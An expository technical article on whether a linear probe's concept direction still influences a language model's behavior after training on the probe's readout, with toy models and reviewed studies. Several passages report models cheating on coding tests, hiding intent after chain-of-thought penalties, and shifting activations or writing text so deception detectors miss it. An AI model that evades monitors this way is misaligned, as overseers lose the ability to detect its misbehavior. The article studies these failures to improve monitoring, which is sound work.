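# Testing whether a concept direction still drives a model's behavior after training on it

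## Concept directions, rewards built on them, and the question a causal test answers

A large language model represents each piece of text it processes as a vector of numbers, and these vectors often contain information about abstract properties, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Many concepts can be read from a single direction in the vector space. Researchers first used these readings to monitor models, and more recently have used them in training, rewarding or penalizing a model according to the reading. After such training, the reading may still match the concept even though the direction no longer influences the model's behavior. Testing for that influence requires changing the value along the direction while the model runs and recording how its behavior changes.

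### Reading a concept from an activation

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The activation h is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token, and it usually has a few thousand entries.

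A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. To build one, a researcher collects labeled texts, runs them through the model, stores the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a weight vector w and a number b so that w·h + b comes out high where the concept is present. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) applies this recipe to models that control robots. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies it to harmfulness and dishonesty in chat models, with a score above zero marking the unwanted property. Dividing w by its own length gives a unit vector u, the concept direction. The readout of an activation is then the dot product

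u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d,

which measures how far h extends along u. In a toy space of two dimensions, take u = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) has a readout of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. So does the activation (2.8, 0.4), because the readout ignores everything perpendicular to u.

There are two common ways to find u. One subtracts the mean activation over negative examples, μ₋, from the mean over positive examples, μ₊, and scales the difference to length one. The other is logistic regression, which picks w and b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible, and then scales w to length one. The two directions can differ noticeably. If both classes have a bell-shaped spread with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal logistic weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Logistic regression therefore gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for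 unrelated reasons, and it may use a coordinate that is unrelated to the concept but helps cancel noise. This improves classification but doesn't guarantee that the model's later layers combine the same coordinates.

Linear probes need little data. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a linear probe on the last token of a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 after 100 training questions and 0.834 after 1,000. Macro-F1 averages classification quality over the classes, and 1 is perfect. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the score by at most 0.006. The linear probe takes little enough compute to grade every answer in a training run, which is how the paper used it.

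The usual measure of a readout's quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher readout than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Why2Speak* (2026) found AUROC more reliable than raw accuracy for probes when one class is much larger than the other. If 95 of 100 statements are true, a probe that gives every statement the same readout and labels them all "true" is 95 percent accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the readouts, so adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. Because the readouts come only from activations at the probed layer, AUROC does not measure what the model does with those activations afterwards.

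### Three ways a readout enters training

The most direct method is to put the probe's readout into the loss and backpropagate through the probe, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes* does. For a single linear probe with score z(h) = w·h + b, each token contributes a loss of max(0, 1 + z(h)), and a second term penalizes drift from the original model on ordinary instructions. Wherever the first term is positive, its gradient with respect to h is w, so each update adjusts the model's weights in whatever way most easily moves the activation against w. The first term does not score the text the model writes, so behavior improves only if the easiest way to move the activation also improves behavior.

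A second arrangement uses reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the probe scores the model's activations, and that score becomes a reward that makes similar answers more or less likely. No gradient passes through the probe, but the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so an update can raise the reward by changing either. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, explains that with a deception probe, the reward does not itself construct a deceptive plan that avoids detection, but training will reinforce such a plan if one arises by chance. How much protection the missing gradient gives is unsettled, and Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, lists it among the things he does not know. A commenter on his essay guesses that reinforcement learning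 is the worse option, because backpropagation would mostly defeat the one probe, while reinforcement learning might produce evasion that also works against others.

In the third arrangement, the trained model writes text, a frozen copy of the original model processes it, and the probe reads the frozen copy's activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a generator of practice tasks this way and points out that the reward depends only on the task's text and the frozen model, so the generator can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by directly shifting the activations the probe reads. Training can still go wrong, because some text may score well on the frozen copy for the wrong reasons.

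### *Features as Rewards*

The best-documented case of the frozen-copy arrangement comes from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They used roughly 20,000 prompts calling for long, fact-heavy answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labeled the claims in the model's answers, and they trained four probes on those labels. One probe locates factual claims and another estimates whether a claim is hallucinated. If the estimate is high enough, the model must decide in a side conversation whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then write a short passage doing so. The last two probes score the corrections and the retractions, and these scores are the reward, subject to checks on legibility and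 substance. During training, all four probes ran on the base model's activations. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 steps at about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every passage.

The headline result, 58 percent fewer hallucinations on held-out prompts, is for a full system in which the probes run alongside the trained model and pick the best of 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim. Ten points of that reduction come from the trained model hallucinating less when nothing alters its answers. Averaged over three runs, unsupported claims fell from about 17.5 to 15.8 per answer. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 or so are flagged claims that the model fixed or withdrew, minus correct claims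 that it made wrong. Goodfire's web account, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserted corrections already give the untrained model a 24.9 percent reduction. The ten points are the relevant measure of what training did to the model itself, and they seem to come from the reward. When Prasad and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the probes' training data, in a single run, the rate of hallucination in unaltered answers did not improve.

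The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's, with the largest drop, from 69.2 to 67.2, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Its word predictions differed more from the original's on hallucinated claims than on supported ones. The check most relevant here switched the reward probes from the base model's activations to the trained model's. The probes did equally well on both models' activations when used to pick the best of 32 passages, with about 23 percent of correctly flagged hallucinations fixed and about 32 percent properly retracted.

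None of these checks tests how changing an activation affects the output. Prasad and colleagues say in their background section that a probe supports the claim that a model uses a variable when interventions on the associated representation systematically change behavior. But they report no ablation, patching or steering of the trained model, which would remove, replace or add to an internal value. The "interventions" in the paper are written corrections, and its ablations switch off parts of the pipeline. A clustering analysis used the base model's activations even for the trained model's text. The probes are also more complex than a single direction u, since they weigh many tokens with learned attention, and two of the four combine two layers. Anyone testing a direction in this model would first have to extract or fit one.

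Goodfire concludes that changing behavior proved far easier than changing representations. The evidence supports the claim about what the probes can read, since their rankings survived training. It leaves open whether the trained model hallucinates less because it now uses what the probes read or for some other reason. Goodfire also guesses that the original model's machinery for checking facts may be poorly connected to its output. If so, the direction had little influence before training, and training could have increased it. Detecting that change requires running the experiment on the model both before and after training.

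### The claim under test

Suppose the concept is truth and the behavior is the model's answer when asked whether a statement is true. Let B be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". An intervention changes the activation's value along u, and its effect is the average change in B. A claim that the direction has a causal role is a claim about the sign, size and specificity of this effect.

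The change in B must have the predicted sign. Moving activations toward "true" should raise B, and moving them toward "false" should lower it. If B changes in some other way, that shows the model is sensitive to u, but not to truth as the probe defines it.

The size of the effect on B has to be compared with how much B varies when the model runs normally. If B normally differs by 4 between true and false statements, and shifting u·h by the usual gap between the two classes changes B by 3, the direction accounts for much of the behavior. A change in B of 0.05 might be statistically significant with enough examples and still indicate that the model decides by other means.

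The effect of changing an activation along u must be specific in two ways. First, it must exceed the effect of an equal change along a random direction, because any large enough disturbance to an activation will change what a model writes. Second, it must be limited to behavior that involves the concept. A direction that makes the model say "no" to everything would lower B, but it would also change the model's answer when asked whether it can translate a sentence. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) includes a compact version of such a test, on agents trained by reward in an environment that moves between hidden states by fixed rules. The test edits the agent's activation along the direction that encodes the state, checks whether the chosen action changes as those rules predict, and compares the result with a random edit of the same size.

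If removing the component along u changes a behavior, the direction was necessary for that behavior under the conditions of the test. If adding to the component produces the behavior, the direction is sufficient under those conditions. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, so a report that it "matters" is incomplete unless it says which experiment was run. For example, if a model stores truth in two places, either of which can drive its answer, it may respond strongly to a push along one of them but change little when that one is removed. If an answer instead requires two signals at once, say that the statement is true and that someone has asked about it, removing the truth signal stops the answer, but pushing it with no question present does nothing.

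### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers think that nobody should train on such readings at all. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that training on what interpretability tools report teaches the model to defeat the tools people use to detect misbehavior, so developers should train only on final outputs. His main evidence concerns written reasoning rather than activations. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" in a model's chain of thought left most of the misbehavior in place and led models to hide their intent. Byrnes accepts the argument for straightforward training of language models, and would make an exception only for designs in which the reward cannot directly change what the tool reads.

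*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training on outputs alone can also make a model's reasoning look safer than it is, partly because a model that learns to give safe-looking answers also learns to write safe-looking reasoning before them.

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied in February 2026 that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, and that nobody has shown a model's internals to be a worse proxy than others. Some things may be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons. He takes seriously the worry about losing a held-out test, and thinks experiments should address it. One of his critics answered that laboratories will adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. That seems a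 fair description of the incentives, though it is also a reason to run the experiments soon.

Some evidence now exists, but it doesn't clearly support either side. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, training against a fixed probe drove the probe's loss to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, much as Mowshowitz would expect. Updating the probe throughout training reduced harmfulness, but many of the answers were garbled. Nanda had worried more about regularly retrained probes than fixed ones because retraining might leave a concept unreadable by any probe. In this case, fresh probes could still detect harmfulness after training, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before.

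A probe remains useful as a monitor after training only if its AUROC is still high and the model still acts on the probe's direction. If the model has stopped acting on that direction, the probe can still classify test statements correctly yet give no warning when the model's behavior changes. Steering along the direction would also do little to correct the model.

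## How a readout can stay accurate while its direction stops mattering

Researchers train a probe separately from the model it reads, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. Belinkov reviews two experiments with conflicting results on whether a model uses what a probe finds. When Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations with gradients from a probe for grammatical number, the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that a probe could read a property well even when removing it hurt the model's performance only a little.

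If training changes only the weights in layers after the probe, the readout stays the same even if the direction stops affecting the model's behavior. A numerical example with only two internal directions is enough to show this.

### A model with two copies of a concept

Let y be +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false. At some layer, the model's activation is

h = y·u + y·v + noise,

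where u and v are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Each direction carries its own copy of y, so that, apart from noise, u·h = y and v·h = y. The layers above combine the copies into a logit, a score that the function 1/(1 + e^−logit) turns into the probability of answering "yes":

logit = a(u·h) + b(v·h).

The weights a and b set how much each copy contributes to the logit. The probe measures only u·h. Suppose training moves (a, b) from (2, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 2). Since a + b stays at 2, a true statement keeps a logit of 2 and a "yes" probability of 0.88, so the model's answers stay the same even though the weights have changed.

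The readout gives no sign of it either. If the noise along u has a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.92 before training. Neither a nor b appears in u·h, so it is still 0.92 afterwards. Removing the component along u, on the other hand, sets u·h to zero and leaves only b(v·h). For a true statement, ignoring noise, the results are:

| Weights (a, b) | AUROC of the readout | P("yes"), normal run | P("yes"), u removed | Drop in probability | Drop in logit |
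|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1) the direction has lost half its weight, and the effect of removing it has fallen by exactly half in logits but by about 61 percent in probabilities. The two figures differ because the logistic curve is steep near a probability of 0.5 and flat near 1, so lowering the logit from 2 to 1 reduces the probability less than lowering it from 1 to 0.

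The distortion can be worse. If training raises b to 2 and leaves a at 2, the normal probability becomes 0.98, and removing u lowers it to 0.88. The drop is 0.10, about a quarter of the original, even though the later layers weigh u exactly as before. Computing the retained share from probabilities would therefore suggest a large loss, while computing it from logits would show none.

If the noise in the two copies is independent, ordinary training for correct answers favors moving some weight from u to v, because using both copies makes the answers more reliable. The variance that noise adds to the logit is a² + b², which is 4 at (2, 0), 2 at (1, 1) and 4 again at (0, 2). Reducing this variance is therefore no reason to abandon u altogether. Getting to (0, 2) takes either random drift among weights that give similar answers or something that makes u less useful than v. A reward that disturbs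 the value along u could make it less useful.

### What it means for a model to use a concept

The model at (0, 2) no longer uses u, but it still uses truth, which it now gets from v. Harding's (2023) philosophical account in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* helps distinguish these two claims. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property in a particular case.

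Each criterion has its own experiment. To show that an activation carries information about a property, a researcher trains a probe on it and checks that the probe predicts the property on unseen inputs. To show that the system uses the information, the researcher changes the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 percent probability and "are" at 1 percent. If the model uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should move both probabilities toward 50 percent. A change to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were" would also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the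 model uses number.

The requirement to affect every plausible probe is demanding. Removing u at (1, 1) or (0, 2) does not meet it, because a different probe can still recover y from v. Concluding from the (0, 2) result that the model ignores truth would be a false negative, which refitting a probe after the ablation would expose. Removing u tests only a claim about u, since testing a claim about the concept requires removing every copy of it. A developer who rewarded the readout needs to test both claims, but the one about u is more pressing because the monitor reads u and any steering would push along u.

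Suppose that, at (0, 2), noise flips the copy along v for one true statement, so that v·h = −1. The logit becomes −2, and the model answers "no" with probability 0.88. Restoring v·h to +1, which is Harding's experiment for misrepresentation, corrects the answer, while changing u·h has no effect. The noise leaves u·h at +1, so the monitor reads "true" for a statement that the model is treating as false.

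Philosophers disagree about whether the last criterion, misrepresentation, belongs in a definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts criteria close to information and use but leaves out misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria to a small network that compares pairs of inputs, and suggests that a wrongly set internal variable may help explain a wrong output. The correction experiment is useful either way because it identifies which copy the model acted on when it made a mistake.

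### How the two come apart

**Later layers stop reading u.** What an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore warns that high probe accuracy at a layer may reflect information the model encoded many layers earlier. If training reduces the later layers' weights on u, the old signal remains in the stream and the probe still detects it.

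Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probes can accurately read information from activations that do not affect a model's output. They trained a 12-layer vision model to count shapes. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the parts of the image containing objects, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count no longer changed the model's answer. The model produces its answer from a special token. Probes could read the count from that token with about 90 percent accuracy from the middle layers onward, but replacing its activations changed the answer only in the last few layers. Huang and Chang replaced whole activations and tested 20 pairs of images. They also compared layers of one finished model, so they did not observe training remove the effect of information that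 probes could still read.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that encode a word's parent category and tested whether they control the model's word predictions. In two Llama models, the directions scored relatively well on both accuracy and control. In Qwen3 14B, they were often reasonably accurate but had little control over the predictions. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

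**A duplicate takes over.** This is the path from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and it needs a copy that later layers can read. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that a direction may be only one of several places where a model holds a feature. They also mention backup components, which are inactive in normal runs and become active when a researcher changes the value along the direction. Ablating u can have a small effect either because a duplicate in regular use has displaced it or because a backup has become active. In the second case, the model relies on u for every ordinary input and switches to the backup only because of the experiment, so the small effect understates how much u matters in normal use.

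**The direction only ever encoded a correlate.** In this case, u didn't encode the concept even before training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually detects how common a word is. Suppose that 95 percent of the true statements in a test set are written in the style of an encyclopedia, and only 5 percent of the false ones are. A readout that detects only this style has an AUROC of 0.95, but rewarding it teaches the model to write like an encyclopedia.

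A probe can also find a property that is useless for the model's task. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. In such a case, a test on the original model would show that the probe's direction had little influence from the start.

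A single direction can also mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model, while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke down the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few feature directions. They ranked the features first by alignment with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common.

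Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 percent of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27 percent. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 percent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The probe's readout showed the opposite pattern, moving by 24 percent for the probe-only features and 5 percent for the shared ones. On held-out statements, the gap in answers was smaller, with 12 percent changed for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones.

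Some of that gap is built into the method, since Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The more informative result is that the answer depended little on the features that contribute most to the probe. Their probe direction as a whole does influence the model's behavior, so a direction can pass a causal test even if much of what the probe reads along it has little effect. Training could then remove the part the model uses and leave a readout that still ranks statements well using the rest.

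### When a direction gains influence and loses its meaning

Training can also make a direction start affecting the answer while it stops tracking truth. Suppose the two-direction model starts at (0, 2), where u tracks truth accurately but has no effect. Training then moves the weights to (2, 0) and replaces the signal along u with s, which is +1 when the model writes in a confident tone and −1 when it doesn't. If tone is unrelated to truth, the AUROC falls to 0.5. When s = +1, removing u lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.88 to 0.50. These numbers match the top row of the table above, where u carried truth, so a researcher who ran only the ablation would conclude that u still did.

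Rewarding the model for a high readout along u, whether or not the statement is true, could plausibly lead later layers to use that value for something other than truth, such as choosing between confident and hedged wording. Pushing along u would then make the model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

A mismatch between what can be read from activations and what affects the output can also occur without further training. In the counting model, the middle-layer activations for an object carried only weak information about the total, yet Huang and Chang could change the answer from 1 to 2 by replacing one of them. Makelov and colleagues call a direction "dormant" if it can steer the output but its value hardly differs between the inputs being compared. They call a direction "causally disconnected" if it distinguishes the inputs but cannot affect the output.

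Accuracy and influence therefore have to be measured separately, and for a developer who rewarded the readout each combination has a different meaning:

| | Changing u changes the behavior | Changing u has no effect on the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **The readout tracks the concept** | The monitor reads a signal that the model acts on, and steering along u may still correct the model. The reward may have worked through u. | The monitor classifies test statements correctly but may miss a change in behavior. Steering along u will not help. Any improvement in behavior came about some other way. |
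| **The readout does not track the concept** | The reward now pays for something other than the concept, and that something affects what the model does. Steering along u will have effects that the concept does not predict. | The direction is useless for monitoring and for steering. A refitted direction may still work for either. |

Most real directions will fall somewhere between the cells.

### Which weights each kind of training can change

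The arrangements for training on a readout differ in which of the model's weights they can reach, and this affects which kinds of separation to expect. Write θₖ for the weights of layer k. On a fixed text, the activation h at layer L depends on the weights of layers 1 to L and on no others. If a loss ℓ depends only on the probe's score z = w·h + c at that layer, then

∂ℓ/∂θₖ = (dℓ/dz) · w·(∂h/∂θₖ) for k ≤ L, and

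∂ℓ/∂θₖ = 0 for k > L.

The text counts as fixed even when the model itself wrote it, because backpropagation does not pass through the choice of one token over another. In the two-direction model, a and b belong to layers above the probe, so the probe loss cannot move them. (A model that shares weights between early and late layers would be an exception.)

Real training runs usually add a second term to the loss. In the harmfulness experiments of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, this term is a penalty on drift, which compares the model's word predictions with the original model's. The probe reads layer 19, but every layer has adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights. The probe loss gives no gradient to the adapters above layer 19, but the penalty can still change them because it depends on every layer. The penalty contributes nothing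 at the first step, when the predictions are identical. Once the probe loss has shifted the activations, the penalty pushes all the layers to restore the original predictions on harmless instructions. One way to do this is to make the later layers less sensitive to the direction the probe reads. The honesty experiments use probes at layers 20 to 35, so the probe loss reaches far more of the network by itself.

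A policy gradient, the usual method in reinforcement learning for language models, works through the text. *Selective Rollout* (2026) writes the loss as

ℓ = −A · log p(text),

where A, the advantage, says how much better the text scored than expected, and log p(text) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) likewise describes GRPO, a widely used version of the method, as updating the model through the log-probability of the sampled token. The model computes these probabilities from its last layer, which depends on all the layers below, so the gradient reaches every layer.

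Suppose the two-direction model at (2, 0) answers "yes" to a true statement. The derivative of log p("yes") is (1 − 0.88)(u·h) = 0.12 with respect to a and (1 − 0.88)(v·h) = 0.12 with respect to b. Rewarding the answer therefore increases both weights equally, even though b started at zero, because the duplicate direction v agrees with u. If something else holds a + b constant, the weights move toward (1, 1).

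A policy gradient also leaves something out when the probe runs on the model in training. The average reward is the sum, over all possible texts, of p(text) · R(text, θ), where R depends on the weights θ because the activations do. Its full gradient has two parts:

the average of R · ∇log p(text), plus the average of ∇R(text, θ).

Policy-gradient methods compute only the ∇log p(text) term and treat R as a constant. They make high-scoring texts more likely, but no term in the update pushes the activations for a given text toward a better score, so those activations change only as a side effect. When a frozen copy of the original model supplies the activations, as in *Features as Rewards*, R does not depend on θ, so the omitted gradient of R is zero.

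Which kinds of separation each training method produces is inferred here, not measured. A loss backpropagated through a single probe should mostly change what the lower layers write, so the concept is likely to move to a duplicate, or the model is likely to satisfy the probe through a correlate. The later layers should stop reading u mainly when another term in the loss changes them. A policy gradient can shift weight between copies above the probe or make the later layers stop reading u, even if training doesn't specifically discourage the use of u. It can also exploit a correlate by favoring texts that score well for the wrong reason. All of these outcomes are also possible with the frozen-copy arrangement, which does nothing to preserve u's influence.

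In the fixed-probe runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted together along the probe's direction. The two groups stayed separable, but the harmful ones crossed the probe's threshold. In the two-direction model at (2, 0), a shift of −3 along u would cut the probability of "yes" for a true statement from 0.88 to 0.02. The harmful behavior persisted in the fixed-probe runs, so either the later layers depended little on the probe's direction or other changes in the network compensated for the shift. These explanations are hard to tell apart without an intervention. If the network only learned to correct for a constant offset, the direction could have kept its full causal role.

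The direction may also have had little influence before training. Both models in those experiments already complied with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 without its refusal behavior, and the other was a Mistral model that its developers never trained to refuse. The paper cites earlier work in which models encoded harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still comply.

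### Drift without any reward on the readout

A direction can also change during training that doesn't involve the probe. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in a coding environment where models naturally learn to cheat on tests. They added a penalty from a deception detector that reads the model's activations. They distinguish models that stay honest from two kinds that deceive. In the first kind, the activations change so that deceptive text no longer triggers the detector. In the second, the model learns to write deceptive text that the detector misses.

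The activations changed because of drift during reinforcement learning, with or without the penalty. The penalty encouraged only the evasive text, and Taufeeque and colleagues show that theory predicts this for policy-gradient methods. This agrees with the derivation above, in which the update favors some texts over others but never directly optimizes the activations for a given text. They also found that a strong enough detector penalty, combined with a strong enough penalty on departing from the original model, can produce honest behavior. The conference version of *The Obfuscation Atlas* makes the stronger claim that this combination does so reliably.

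Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found something similar with a different method. They had a small Gemma model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then trained it to prefer the least toxic reply over the most toxic. In some runs a probe judged toxicity from the original model's activations, and in another an ordinary text classifier did. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 percent to 14 with one probe and to 11 with the classifier. New probes fitted after training detected toxicity less well in the model trained with the classifier (AUROC 0.77) than in the model trained with the probe (0.93).

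In separate experiments, Wehner and Fritz backpropagated through a fixed probe while training the model on toxic comments. The probes used in training had an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96, slightly below the 0.97 after the same training without a probe penalty. That fits the idea that a gradient through a probe acts directly on the activations the probe reads. All these results come from a single random seed. The toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts, so the three-point gap between probe and classifier is a difference of three replies. None of the measurements involved changing an activation, so they don't show whether toxicity directions still influenced either model's behavior.

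Drift complicates any before-and-after test of a direction's causal role. If the direction has less influence after training, the reward on its readout may be the cause, or the same training without that reward might have had the same effect. Distinguishing these explanations requires a control run with the same data and number of steps but no reward on the readout.

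## Choosing which direction to test after training

A control run separates the effect of the reward from ordinary drift, but a researcher still has to choose which direction to intervene on in the trained model. Training can change the direction along which a model represents a concept, and two fitting methods can produce different directions even for a model that hasn't been retrained. Whether a model passes the test can therefore depend on which direction the researcher chooses.

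### Three candidates

The frozen direction is the one whose readout was rewarded, kept as it was before training. It matters most in practice because the existing monitor and any existing steering use it.

A researcher refits the direction by running the original labeled texts through the trained model and applying the original fitting method to the new activations. Testing the refitted direction shows whether the model still acts on the concept somewhere the method can find. Any flaw in the original texts also affects the refit. After one harmfulness run in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the model turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, and a freshly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper presents this as a sign that harmfulness is still detectable. A probe that had partly learned vocabulary instead of harmfulness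 would also score "bomb" highly, and its direction would be a poor choice for a causal test.

The third candidate is a direction found by a different method or from independent texts. In the same paper's honesty experiments, before any training, a probe fitted on examples of instructed lying had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out examples of the same kind, but only 0.73 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. A direction fitted to dishonesty under pressure might differ from one fitted to instructed lying and have a different effect.

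If the developer keeps updating the probe during training, the reward is based on different directions at different times. Both the first and last versions of the probe are worth testing. Testing the first shows what happened to the original encoding of the concept, and the last is the one a developer would most likely keep as a monitor.

The table below assumes that the original direction affected behavior before training.

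| Which direction affects behavior after training | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen and refitted** | The rewarded direction has kept a causal role. If the two directions are nearly parallel, this is really one result. If they are far apart, the model may be using two copies of the concept. | How large each effect is compared with the effect before training |
| **Refitted only** | The model still acts on the concept but writes it elsewhere. The old monitor and steering vector need replacing. | Whether the frozen readout still ranks examples well, which could hide the problem |
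| **Frozen only** | The old direction still influences the output, perhaps with a new meaning. The refit found a copy or a correlate that the model doesn't use. | Whether the frozen readout still tracks the concept |
| **Neither** | The model may have stopped using the concept. It may also use it at another layer, through a backup, or in a form that no single direction captures. | An independent direction and other layers |

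### What movement does to a test of the frozen direction

The usual measure of how far a direction has moved is the cosine between its old and new versions, which for unit vectors is their dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When the cosine is moderate, the result of a causal test can depend heavily on which version is used.

Suppose that after training the model writes truth along a new unit vector r, and the later layers read it from there:

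h = y·r + noise, logit = 2(r·h).

Let c = u·r be the cosine between the frozen direction u and the new direction r. Ablating u replaces the activation h with h − (u·h)u. Ignoring noise, this reduces r·h from y to y − c²y, so ablating u has c² times the effect of ablating r. Pushing a fixed distance along u has c times the effect of pushing the same distance along r.

If u had its full effect before training and its cosine with the refitted direction r is now 0.45, a researcher who tested only u would report a retained share of 0.20 from the ablation and 0.45 from the push, even though the model relies on truth exactly as much as before. Ablating r would give a retained share of 1.

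The frozen readout may separate true from false statements almost as well after the direction moves, even though the gap between their average readouts also shrinks to c times its full size. If the noise is normally distributed with the same spread in all directions, and the full gap is d standard deviations, the AUROC along u is Φ(c·d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 6 and c = 0.45, the AUROC is 0.97 along the frozen direction and essentially 1 along the refitted one. So the readout can look almost perfect when the ablation has lost four-fifths of its effect. With d = 2, the loss is easier to see, because the AUROC is 0.74 along the frozen direction and 0.92 along the refitted one.

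A network's representations can move in this way without changing its outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which can be analyzed exactly because each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. In these networks, many settings of the weights produce the same outputs from different internal activations. When the weights moved at random among these settings, a decoder fitted to the initial activations quickly lost accuracy, although the outputs stayed the same. So if the frozen direction fails in a language model, that alone is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the concept.

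### How far directions move in language models

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) measured this movement in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. It compared the base model with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on grade-school math problems. The concept was whether a prompt calls for reasoning or factual recall. Nabi took 200 math problems from two datasets and 200 trivia questions from two others, roughly matched the groups for length, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in all 28 layers.

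A single direction separated math prompts from trivia prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 at the best layer both before and after GRPO, but the direction changed during training. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.453 for the difference of means and 0.445 for logistic regression. Both cosines were high in the earliest layers and fell to about 0.17 near layer 15. Training also changed more than this direction, since the average cosine between the two models' activations on the same prompt fell from 0.99 in the first layer to 0.49 in the last.

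The AUROC of 1.00 after training comes from a direction refitted to the trained model. Nabi does not report how well the old direction ranks the new activations, which matters to anyone using a frozen monitor. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the direction may mostly separate math vocabulary from trivia vocabulary. The study covers one model and one trained checkpoint, and Nabi had no control over the training. It includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether either direction affected the model's answers.

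A cosine of 0.45 also needs a baseline. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of Qwen3-0.6B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in size, so the old and new directions still have a lot in common. At the other end, two fits to the same unchanged model will not have a cosine of 1 if they use different texts. For the difference of means, the expected value is roughly

‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2T/n),

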